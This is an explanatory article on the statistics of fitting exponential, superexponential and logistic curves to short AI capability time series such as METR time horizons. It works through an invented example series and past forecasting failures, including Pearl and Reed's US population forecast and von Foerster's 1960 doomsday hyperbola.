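# Telling exponential, superexponential and logistic growth apart in short AI time series

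## The three growth curves and the data they are fitted to

Researchers who study the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) often work from a time series, which lists AI models with their release dates and a number for each, such as a test score or the amount of computation used to train it. They fit a curve to these points and extend it to make a forecast. They choose among three kinds of curve. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year. Superexponential growth multiplies it by a factor that keeps rising. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Most of the series are noisy and cover only a few years, and over such a short period the three curves can be too similar for the data to show which is right.

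Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they take a person. All four curves fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts can differ by years. The exponential curve reaches one-month tasks in September 2028, while an accelerating curve reaches them in November 2027. For tasks that take 125 years of work, a threshold Moss took from a forecast of automated coding, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either threshold.

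### The growth laws

Here x is the quantity and t is time in years. A growth law gives dx/dt, the speed at which x rises, in terms of x.

The exponential law is dx/dt = rx. The growth rate, meaning dx/dt divided by x, is the constant r, so the doubling time is constant at 0.693/r. With r = 2.08 per year, x doubles every four months and grows by a factor of 8 each year.

For superexponential growth the usual law is dx/dt = rx^(1+e), where e is a number above 0 (not the base of natural logarithms). Economists and others call this hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is now rx^e, which rises as x rises. If x starts at 1, the solution is

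x = (1 − ert)^(−1/e)

and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(er). An infinite value at a finite date looks like a trick, but the arithmetic is simple. Each doubling of x multiplies the growth rate by 2^e, so each doubling takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before. With r = 2.08 and e = 0.1 the first doubling takes 3.9 months, the next 3.6, the next 3.4, and infinitely many of these shrinking intervals add up to only 4.8 years. Halve e and the wait doubles to 9.6 years; double it and the wait falls to 2.4. A forecast of this kind therefore hangs on e. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, makes the same complaint about a well-known forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: it is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential growth will be, and there is little data on that.

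The logistic law is dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling on x. It goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), argued that exponential growth must slow and stop as resources run out. While x is small beside K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When x reaches half of K, its proportional growth rate has fallen to half of r. This is the inflection point, where the monthly gain in x stops rising and begins to shrink.

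A further curve belongs here because forecasters use it so often. The log-quadratic curve adds a squared term to the logarithm of an exponential:

log₂ x = a + bt + ct²

Its growth rate, in doublings per year, is b + 2ct. If c is positive, the rate rises by the same amount every year, so growth is superexponential, but x stays finite at every date. Moss chose this curve as the simplest one that accelerates and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

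The difference between the log-quadratic and hyperbolic curves affects what we can conclude from evidence of acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies AI that speeds up AI research and warns against assuming that all superexponential growth leads to a singularity, where growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Each round of the feedback loop takes time, and a singularity occurs only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity looks much more likely, and that returns measured over a finite period cannot show which kind of growth is happening.

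The table shows four curves that start at 1 and initially grow at three doublings a year. The log-quadratic curve's growth rate rises by 0.6 doublings a year each year, the hyperbolic curve has e = 0.1, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years from start | Exponential | Log-quadratic | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 64 | 147 | 216 | 60 |
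| 3 | 512 | 3,330 | 17,600 | 339 |
| 4 | 4,100 | 114,000 | 55 million | 804 |
| 5 | 32,800 | 5.9 million | infinite at 4.8 years | 970 |

### Linear and log scales

On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal amounts. Exponential, log-quadratic and hyperbolic growth look much alike on this scale, with a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. The logistic curve has a distinct S shape, but this is visible only after the curve has passed its inflection point.

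On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 15 minutes to 30 is as long as the step from 8 hours to 16. In base 2, one unit is one doubling, and exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. The log-quadratic curve bends upward as a parabola, and the hyperbolic curve bends upward until it is vertical. The logistic curve starts straight, bends downward and ends flat. The three kinds of growth therefore differ in their curvature on a log scale, which is zero for exponential, positive for superexponential and negative for logistic growth.

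In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth*, the world population points after 3000 BCE lie systematically above the straight exponential line. This upward curvature contradicts the logistic law. The bend is easy to see over five thousand years of history, but AI researchers have far less data.

### Four kinds of series

Most of the disputes centre on time horizons. METR gives AI models software tasks of known length and estimates, from their successes and failures, the length at which each model succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks and 26 AI models in METR's public data, which end with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Researchers usually fit trend lines only to the record-setting models, which leaves fewer points. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that an S-curve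 is at least as plausible as an exponential. They use 15 AI models from February 2019 to November 2025, but only three of these came out before March 2023, and ten came out in the last 18 months of that period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

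Scores on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, stop at 100 per cent, so they level off whether or not AI ability does. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It lists 23 record-setting AI models on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2026: 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and 10 others. Only 18 of the 23 set a record across both groups, because five of the non-reasoning models appeared after a reasoning model had already scored higher. The ECI has no natural zero, so doubling a score has no meaning, and a steady gain in points is the counterpart of a straight line on a log scale. Nguyen and Fithian give some support for this reading, because they estimated similar ability scores from METR's tasks and found that, after rescaling, these matched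 the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has the longest data series. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), it doubled every five to six months for frontier models between 2010 and 2024, which is about 28 to 34 doublings.

Companies announce user numbers at irregular intervals, and have given a handful of data points in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. User numbers, at least, must have a ceiling, since no service can have more users than there are people.

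### Scatter, intervals and held-out data

No simple curve passes through every point. The vertical gap between a point and the fitted curve is a residual, and the residual scatter is the typical size of these gaps. On a base-2 log scale, the scatter is in doublings, so a scatter of half a doubling means that a typical point lies a factor of 1.4 above or below the curve. Some of the scatter reflects real differences between AI models, which can be better or worse than the trend for their date. The rest is measurement error, which can be large. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings wide.

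A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that would capture the true value 95 times in 100, provided that its assumptions about the curve and the noise hold. Moss's exponential curve predicts that 125-year tasks will arrive between June 2031 and October 2033, and Moss's log-quadratic curve predicts between July 2028 and March 2032. These ranges are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, and they overlap by only nine months. Each accounts for uncertainty about the parameters of its own formula but not for the chance that the other formula is right, so quoting just one understates the uncertainty.

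Fitting a curve means finding the one that passes closest to the data points, while extrapolating it means assuming that the same law holds beyond them. A good fit is weak evidence for that assumption. In the table above, the four curves differ by less than 0.4 doublings after one year, which a scatter of half a doubling would easily hide. After four years, the highest and lowest are 16 doublings apart. Even knowing the right type of curve may not be enough. *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a blog post by the mathematician John D. Cook, describes points simulated from a logistic curve, where the early points alone are not enough to determine the ceiling. The law can also change. The hyperbolic-type curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth* fits population well from 10,000 BCE to 1700 CE, after which population departed from the curve and grew much faster.

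The usual safeguard is to hold out some observations, fit the curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-out ones. Nguyen and Fithian do this with METR's tasks. They split the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fit to four, score the predictions on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. This is a sound test of how well a method predicts success on unfamiliar tasks. Their fits don't use release dates, however, so it doesn't test a growth curve, and they don't present it as doing so.

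Testing a growth curve requires holding out the latest AI models and predicting them from the earlier ones. With 15 points, holding out the last five leaves only ten to fit, and the fit loses the points most likely to show a bend. Ge and colleagues judged their S-curve on the same points they had fitted it to, citing the small dataset.

### The worked series

Real series mix all these difficulties, so it is useful to take them one at a time in an invented series whose true growth is known. The series used here has 15 AI models evenly spaced over 2.5 years. The quantity doubles three times a year on average, with a scatter of half a doubling. This four-month doubling time is close to the 4.3 months that Moss estimates from METR's recent data.

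Over the 2.5 years the trend rises by 7.5 doublings, a factor of 181. From one AI model to the next it rises by only 0.54 doublings, barely more than the scatter. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a little over one model in five will score below its predecessor even though the underlying trend keeps rising. A published list of record-setters would leave out those dips, but the remaining points would still be scattered around the trend.

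The plain exponential projection extends the straight line on the log scale for two more years. It starts from the line's value at the end of the data rather than from the last data point, which may be half a doubling off. At three doublings a year, two years make six doublings, a factor of 64. If the quantity were a time horizon that began at 5 minutes, the line would reach about 15 hours when the data end and about 965 hours two years later, nearly six months of full-time work. Other forecasts for the same date can be compared with this baseline in doublings. For example, a forecast of 128 times the line's value at the end of the data is one doubling above the baseline, which equals four months of growth at the baseline's pace.

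## Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

The plain exponential projection assumes that the worked series will keep growing at the same rate for two more years. But the same 15 points could lie on a logistic curve that is about to level off. The gap between the two curves at the end of the data depends only on what fraction of the ceiling the quantity has reached.

### The gap in doublings

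The logistic law dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) has the solution

x = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt))

where the starting value determines the constant A. Long before the inflection point, Ae^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so x is almost exactly (K/A)e^(rt). Call this the early exponential. Dividing the logistic curve by it gives

x ÷ (K/A)e^(rt) = Ae^(−rt)/(1 + Ae^(−rt)) = 1 − x/K

The last step holds because x/K = 1/(1 + Ae^(−rt)). On a base-2 log scale, the gap between the logistic curve and the early exponential is therefore log₂(1 − x/K), which is negative because the logistic curve is always lower. The gap depends on r and t only through x/K, so fast-growing and slow-growing curves have the same gap at the same share of the ceiling.

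In the table, growth starts at three doublings a year. The timing column depends on that rate and the others do not.

| Share of ceiling reached | Doublings below early exponential | Growth rate, as share of initial rate | Time from inflection point | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 99% | 27 months before | 6.6 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 95% | 17 months before | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 90% | 13 months before | 3.3 |
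| 25% | 0.42 | 75% | 6 months before | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | at inflection | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 25% | 6 months after | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 10% | 13 months after | 0.2 |

As the quantity rises from 1% to 25% of the ceiling, it doubles more than four times but falls less than half a doubling behind the exponential. Single points in the worked series scatter by half a doubling.

### What refitting hides

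Even these gaps are larger than what an analyst could see. The analyst has only the data points, not the early exponential, and a straight line fitted to those points will tilt to follow the bend, leaving smaller gaps.

Suppose the worked series starts at three doublings a year and ends at 25% of its ceiling. Its last point is then 0.42 doublings below the early exponential. Without scatter, the best-fitting line through the 15 points rises by 2.87 doublings a year, a doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 4.0. The last point is 0.15 doublings below this line, the first is 0.08 below it, and the points in the middle are at most 0.07 above it. If every point also had scatter of half a doubling, an analyst who knew the exact shape of the bend and tested for it with a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect it about one time in eight. If the series ran to the inflection point, the chance would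 still be only 29%.

The forecasts differ far more than the fits. A time horizon that began at 5 minutes would have reached about 11 hours when the data end, and its ceiling would be 45 hours. The logistic curve therefore has only two doublings left, while the plain exponential projection has six in the next two years. At the end of those two years, the refitted line predicts about 670 hours, slightly less than the plain exponential projection, and the logistic curve predicts 43 hours.

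The choice of scale also affects how alike the curves look. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−t)) has a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at t = 0. From t = −5 up to the inflection point, it is never more than 0.018 away from the exponential 0.51e^(0.69t), so the two are hard to tell apart by eye on an ordinary plot. On a log scale they separate at the early end, where the exponential is 1.3 doublings higher at t = −5. That difference is hard to see on a linear plot because both values are close to zero. A log scale therefore helps if the early measurements have small relative errors, but it doesn't solve the problem, because someone working on that scale would fit a different exponential that matches the early points better.

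### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Even if an analyst knows that growth is logistic, they must still estimate the initial growth rate, the ceiling and the date of the inflection point. Three perfect measurements would determine all of them, but with noisy measurements the ceiling is very hard to estimate.

Under the logistic law, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), so the proportion by which growth has slowed equals the share of the ceiling reached. If growth has slowed by 10%, the ceiling is ten times the current value; if by 5%, twenty times. The ceiling is hard to estimate because the current value must be divided by this small, poorly measured proportion. In the worked series, an analyst could fit one line to the first seven AI models and another to the last seven. If the series ends at 25% of its ceiling, the true slopes differ by 0.31 doublings a year, but the standard error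 of the estimated difference (its typical error from scatter alone) is 0.75. The analyst could easily find no slowing, which would imply an infinite ceiling.

The date of the inflection point is uncertain for the same reason, but less so. With the early exponential held fixed, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by exactly one doubling time. If the quantity doubles every four months, an estimate of the ceiling that is off by a factor of 1,000 puts the date off by about 40 months.

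Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) make this argument for S-curves in general in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. They write the growth rate as k times a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data are informative about k but contain almost no information about the damping. In a logistic curve, the damping sets in gradually from the start, so early data show a faint trace of it, but other S-curves show no early damping at all. One of the paper's examples grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would fit every higher ceiling equally well. An analyst who assumes a logistic curve gets a finite ceiling from early data, but part of that estimate comes from the assumption.

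They also ran a simulation in which the assumption was true, using a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They sampled five points before the inflection point, the last at 27% of the ceiling. They added random error to each point with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than the true value of either of the first two points. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it.

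These averages make the procedure look more accurate than it is. Before any data were used, it gave every ceiling from 0 to 2 equal probability, and the true value, 1.0, is the midpoint of that range. Guessing the midpoint without using the data would have been more accurate than either result. The simulation is better evidence that estimates are biased downward when the growth rate is unknown than that the procedure can find the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also note that a single trial is far more uncertain than an average of 500.

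A better-known demonstration is an animation by Constance Crozier, who generated noisy points from an S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. Early forecasts of the plateau were badly wrong, and the fit settled on the right curve only once the points had begun to level off. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a blog post about the animation, cites a rule of thumb from drug-response studies that the data should cover at least 95% of the maximum effect. By that rule, an analyst can estimate a ceiling only after growth has nearly reached it.

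Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis were more optimistic in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), which drew on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. That accuracy is useful, but the conditions are demanding. A 10% error is 0.14 doublings, less than a third of the scatter in the worked series. The data must also reach roughly the inflection point, when only one doubling is left to forecast.

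Their results for shorter series are much less encouraging. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) reproduces a plot of fits to the first 20% of a curve, in which a growth rate 10% lower can go with a ceiling twice as high. The two errors offset each other over the range of the data, so the fits look equally good. In the worked series, the scatter leaves the growth rate uncertain by roughly 10% either way, even if we simplify by assuming a straight line.

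The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, and the estimated inflection point moved with the forecast date until the real one arrived. They observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports the same bias from over 15,000 fits to real data, with the fitted curve flattening as early and as low as the procedure allows. Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the points and keep the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis counts this as bad luck within the expected error, which is fair for one forecast, but the error was in the direction of the known bias.

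### Pearl and Reed's forecast of the US population

The best historical test uses data far cleaner than anything in AI. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 197.27 million people to the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (1940), Pearl, Reed and Kish checked that curve against three new censuses and fitted a second curve to all 16. The table compares both curves with the census counts, in millions. The last two counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 2 million.

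| Year | 1920 curve | 1940 refit | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The forecast was good for thirty years. It was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. Then it failed, and by 1970 the population had passed the ceiling that the curve would approach only after 2100. Refitting the curve with thirty more years of data lowered the ceiling to 184 million, further from what happened, and the refitted curve did worse than the old one at the next census.

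Pearl and Reed's data nearly met the conditions of Debecker and Modis's rule. The 1910 count was 47% of the fitted ceiling, and no census up to then was more than 4% from the curve. By the rule, the true ceiling should have been below about 237 million. The rule failed because US growth did not follow a single logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, as the rule requires. Pearl and colleagues had stated that a population would stay on its curve only if the economic, social and other conditions of its growth did not change seriously. Those conditions did change, with a post-war baby boom and renewed immigration, and no one could have predicted this from the census counts up to 1940.

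This fit also shows both biases that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Its ceiling was 2.1 times the last count, and its inflection point fell in about 1914, four years after the last census included.

### Solar power and other bends called too early

Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, applied the same method to wind and solar power, fitting logistic curves to the world's installed capacity up to 2015, when solar stood at 229 gigawatts (GW). They estimated a ceiling for solar of between 314 and 397 GW, with 95% confidence, and an inflection point in 2013–14. They expected combined wind and solar capacity to level off at about 1,600 GW around 2030, or 1,800 GW in an optimistic scenario. By the end of 2022, solar capacity alone was over 1,000 GW, more than two and a half times the top of the estimated range, and combined capacity had passed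 1,800 GW.

They had evidence for their case. An exponential fitted the capacity figures visibly worse than a logistic curve, and the growth rate of wind power had fallen significantly over the period. They also tested the method on older technologies, using only data from before 1985, and recovered the eventual levels of European hydropower and global nuclear power to within 20%. But by their own estimates, hydropower had passed its inflection point in the late 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983. The test therefore showed that the method works after the inflection point, but the solar forecast relied on it working at or before that point.

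When they added the solar industry's projections for the next few years to the data, the estimated solar ceiling rose to between 665 and 851 GW, a 95% interval that doesn't overlap with the original one. Like Moss's intervals, both intervals didn't account for the possibility that growth was following some other law.

Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, challenged the forecast soon after it appeared. Hansen and colleagues had minimised errors in gigawatts, so the last few years, when capacity was largest, dominated the fit. Rypdal showed that adding the figure for 2016 alone shifted the logistic curve markedly. When Rypdal instead fitted the logarithm of capacity, which weights errors by proportion, the extra year made almost no difference. But the logistic ceiling for wind and solar combined then became unrealistically high, and Rypdal concluded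 that the data did not distinguish exponential from logistic growth. The low ceiling had come partly from the fitting method. Logistic fits therefore do not always place the bend too early, and a fit on a log scale can err in the other direction.

A growth rate can fall without the quantity approaching a ceiling. *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector* (Rypdal, 2018) compares the exponential and logistic curves with a power law, in which a quantity rises in proportion to a fixed power of time. Its relative growth rate falls every year, yet the quantity has no upper limit. A falling growth rate is evidence against a pure exponential, but an analyst needs further evidence to argue for saturation.

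Modis (2005), an expert on the uncertainties of these fits, also called a slowdown too early, declaring in *The end of the internet rush* that the internet's boom years were over. At the time, 68% of Americans and 45% of Europeans were online, but only 8% of people elsewhere, and Modis did not expect significant growth there for a couple of decades. By the end of 2018, 51.2% of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Growth had indeed slowed in the United States, but most potential users lived in countries at a much earlier stage of adoption.

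An epidemic forecast failed more quickly. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) pooled data from many countries to make each country's S-curve more stable. Their average estimate for the United States was 1.76 million total cases, 99% of them by mid-July 2020, but the country had recorded about 20 million by the end of that year. They had warned that forecasts made early in an epidemic are often futile, and theirs was far too low even with the pooled data.

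These cases show that an S-curve forecast can get the ceiling badly wrong despite a good fit, a narrow confidence interval or even decades of accurate forecasts. They were selected because they failed, so they can't show how often S-curve forecasts fail. They also don't make the exponential a safe default, since some of these series did slow down later.

### Does growth have to level off?

A quantity with a physical limit can't keep doubling forever, so an S-curve must eventually fit it better than an exponential. When growth is fast, the bend can come within years even if the limit is far above the current value. The worked series doubles three times a year. If its ceiling is 1,000 times its last value, it reaches its inflection point 3.3 years after the data end. The wait is 6.6 years if the ceiling is a million times the last value, and 10 years if it is a billion times. Anyone who can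 defend an upper limit on the quantity can therefore put a latest date on the bend, provided that growth keeps its pace until then.

However, a latest date tells us much less than a forecast would, because the data look the same whichever of these ceilings is right. Even the lowest of the three puts the last point only 0.0014 doublings below the early exponential, so choosing between 3.3 years and 10 requires knowledge from outside the series. The same is true of a logistic curve fitted to AI time horizons before the trend has visibly bent.

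Oil is a useful example because the amount in the ground is known to be finite. Sandberg and colleagues recount that the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US output did peak in 1970, although it later rose past that level. World output continued to grow despite many further predictions that its peak was near. The supply was limited, but the amount that producers could profitably extract kept changing.

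Ceilings can also move in other ways. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021) describes how Pearl and others predicted one limit after another for the world's population, which passed them all. According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025), Pearl and Reed had themselves suggested that a population might grow in a series of logistic steps, each beginning well before the last had levelled off, so that no plateau would ever appear. Such growth still has a ceiling at every moment, but the ceiling estimated from one step doesn't predict the next, and a series of these steps can look much like an exponential.

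Fitting a logistic curve is far easier when the ceiling K is known from independent evidence, as it roughly is for user numbers. If a quantity x grows logistically, the ratio x/(K − x) grows exactly exponentially all the way to the ceiling. The analyst can fit a straight line to the logarithm of that ratio over time and read off the inflection point as the date when the ratio reaches 1, which is when x is half of K. This leaves two parameters to estimate instead of three. The method still assumes logistic growth, since other S-curves reach their inflection point well above or below half of the ceiling.

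## Why accelerating growth is hard to see in a short series

Accelerating growth curves upward on a log scale, but over two or three years the curve can stay close to a straight line, even if the quantity is heading for infinity.

### A hyperbola far from its infinite date

Another way to write the hyperbolic curve is

x = A/(T − t)^m

where T is the date at which x becomes infinite, and A and m are constants (m is 1/e in the earlier notation). Its growth rate is m/(T − t). The rate therefore depends on how much time remains, and it doubles only when the remaining time halves. A hyperbola with 40 years to go needs 20 years to double its growth rate, and in the first 2.5 of those years the rate rises by only 7%.

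If the worked series followed a hyperbola that became infinite ten years after the last AI model, its pace would rise from 2.7 doublings a year to 3.4. Without scatter, all its points would lie within about 0.14 doublings of the best-fitting straight line. That bend is too small to see by eye amid the scatter.

### A test for curvature

An analyst can test for a bend by fitting the log-quadratic curve, y = a + bt + ct², to the base-2 logarithms of the data and checking whether c is clearly above zero. The test works even if growth isn't hyperbolic, because any smooth acceleration gives a positive c. On a hyperbola, c is roughly the pace at the middle of the window divided by twice the time from there until the curve goes to infinity.

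How precisely can the data determine c? Take n evenly spaced points over S years, each with independent scatter s, and measure time u from the middle of the window. The level and slope of the fitted curve can absorb any constant or steady trend, so only the variation of u² around its own average carries information about c. Over the window, u² has an average of S²/12 and a variance of

S⁴/80 − S⁴/144 = S⁴/180

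The standard error of a fitted coefficient is the scatter divided by the square root of the summed squares of whatever the coefficient multiplies. Here that sum is about nS⁴/180, so

standard error of c ≈ s × √(180/n)/S²

For the worked series this is 0.5 × √12/6.25, or about 0.28. (An exact sum over the 15 points gives 0.24, because the approximation undercounts the two end points. The difference is too small to matter here.)

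The pace changes by 2cS over the window. The usual threshold for detecting acceleration is an estimate of c two standard errors above zero. If the true c is that large, the pace rises by about 2.8 doublings a year, from 1.6 to 4.4, nearly tripling in two and a half years. The test would still miss it about half the time, because scatter is as likely to push the estimate below the threshold as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true c must be 2.8 standard errors above zero, which means a rise from about 1.1 doublings a year to 4.9.

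The table applies the test to hyperbolas that all average three doublings a year over the worked series. The test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and assumes the analyst knows the size of the scatter.

| Infinite date, after last AI model | Doublings a year, at start | Doublings a year, at end | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| 5 years | 2.5 | 3.7 | 14% |
| 2.5 years | 2.2 | 4.3 | 31% |
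| 1.5 years | 1.9 | 5.1 | 52% |
| 1 year | 1.7 | 6.0 | 70% |

So with data like these, the test would miss the acceleration about half the time even if the quantity were on a path to reach infinity in eighteen months. If that point were ten years away, the test would detect acceleration hardly more often than it does when there is none. This matters when researchers fit hyperbolas to time horizons.

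### What undetected curvature does to a forecast

With a curvature of two standard errors, the log-quadratic forecast two years after the data end is 5.6 doublings above the exponential projection, or nearly fifty times higher. In the time-horizon example, the forecast is about 965 hours with the straight line and about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work, with the curve. A downward curvature of the same size is equally hard to distinguish from a straight line, and after the same two years it would leave the quantity barely above the line's value at the end of the data. A finding of "no significant acceleration" in a series this short therefore rules out very little.

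In a milder and more realistic case, the pace rises by 0.6 doublings a year each year, as in the log-quadratic example in the first table, so c is 0.3. The test would detect this acceleration only about one time in five, even though the acceleration raises the two-year forecast eightfold. When the test does detect it, the estimate of c is too high, because only estimates at least 1.8 times the true value pass the threshold. An analyst who uses the straight line until the result is significant, and the curved forecast after that, will usually forecast too low at first and then tend to forecast too high.

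The log-quadratic forecast is also much more sensitive to single measurements than the straight-line forecast. If the last AI model's score is off by half a doubling, the straight-line forecast for two years later moves by about a quarter of a doubling, while the log-quadratic forecast moves by 1.4 doublings.

### Why years matter more than AI models

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of points, but with the square of the window's length. Extra points only average out the scatter, while extra years make the bend itself bigger, because a curve with steady curvature departs from a straight line by an amount that grows with the square of the time. The table shows the effect on the worked series. Its last two columns are for a curvature of two standard errors.

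| Series | Standard error of c | Pace, start to end | Shift in two-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI models, 2.5 years | 0.28 | 1.6 to 4.4 | 5.6 doublings |
| 30 AI models, 2.5 years | 0.20 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 3.9 doublings |
| 15 AI models, 2.5 years, half the scatter | 0.14 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.8 doublings |
| 15 AI models, 5 years | 0.07 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 2.5 doublings |
| 30 AI models, 5 years | 0.05 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.8 doublings |

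Doubling the window cuts the standard error to a quarter. To get the same reduction with a 2.5-year window, an analyst would need sixteen times as many AI models, 240 instead of 15. Halving the scatter reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of models.

The formula also gives the sample size needed to detect a given acceleration. Detecting a c of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 100 AI models if they must all fall within the 2.5 years, but 22 if collection continues at the present rate of six a year until the series covers 3.7 years. Collecting for another fourteen months is clearly easier, if the decision can wait that long.

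Adding older data extends a series without waiting for new data, but it helps only if the curvature was the same throughout. If growth was steady until last year and then sped up, the early points show only the old pace. Uneven spacing can also give a few points a large influence. In the series that Ge and colleagues used, the evidence about long-run curvature depends heavily on the three AI models released before March 2023.

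### Correlated errors

All of this assumes that each point's error is independent of the others, which is doubtful in AI data. Successive models from one developer share methods and training data, and most series use the same test for every model.

An error that shifts every point equally doesn't affect the estimate of c, because the fitted level absorbs it, but errors shared only by neighbouring points make the estimate less precise. If each point's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next one's, fading with distance, the standard error of c in the worked series rises by about a third, to 0.37. An analyst who still used 0.28 would report a false acceleration or slowdown about 14% of the time instead of 5%. If the correlation depends on how close the models' release dates are, testing more AI models from the same 2.5 years would hardly help, because their errors would be mostly the same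 as their neighbours'.

Measurement error that drifts over time is even harder to handle, because it can look exactly like acceleration. Suppose the test overstates the results of the last three AI models in the worked series by one doubling each, perhaps because they are close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. The fitted c then rises by 0.41, about one and a half standard errors, even if growth isn't accelerating. No formula based on the residuals can correct for this. The analyst needs a different test or some independent reason to trust the measurements.

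### The 1960 population hyperbola

The best-known hyperbolic forecast had a far longer series behind it. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they used 24 estimates of world population from the years 0 to 1958. Their hyperbola was

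N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in calendar years. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. They reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards that limit other species.

The date was partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87 plus or minus 5.5 years, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the population scientist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster chose 13 November because it was his birthday. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek argument that humanity should limit population growth before finite resources did. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster. The curve was still a serious fit, so its record is worth checking.

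The curve fitted closely, with a typical deviation of about 7%, or 0.1 doublings, a fifth of the scatter in the worked series. The curvature was also clear. Between the years 0 and 1958, the time left before the curve's infinite date fell from 2,027 years to 69, so its growth rate rose 29-fold, from 0.05% a year to 1.4%. On a log scale, the curve falls as much as 1.8 doublings below a straight line between its ends, which is 18 times the typical deviation. Yet population doubled fewer than five times over that period, compared with 7.5 times in the worked series. The growth rate in the worked series would rise as much only if its infinite date were about a month after the last AI model.

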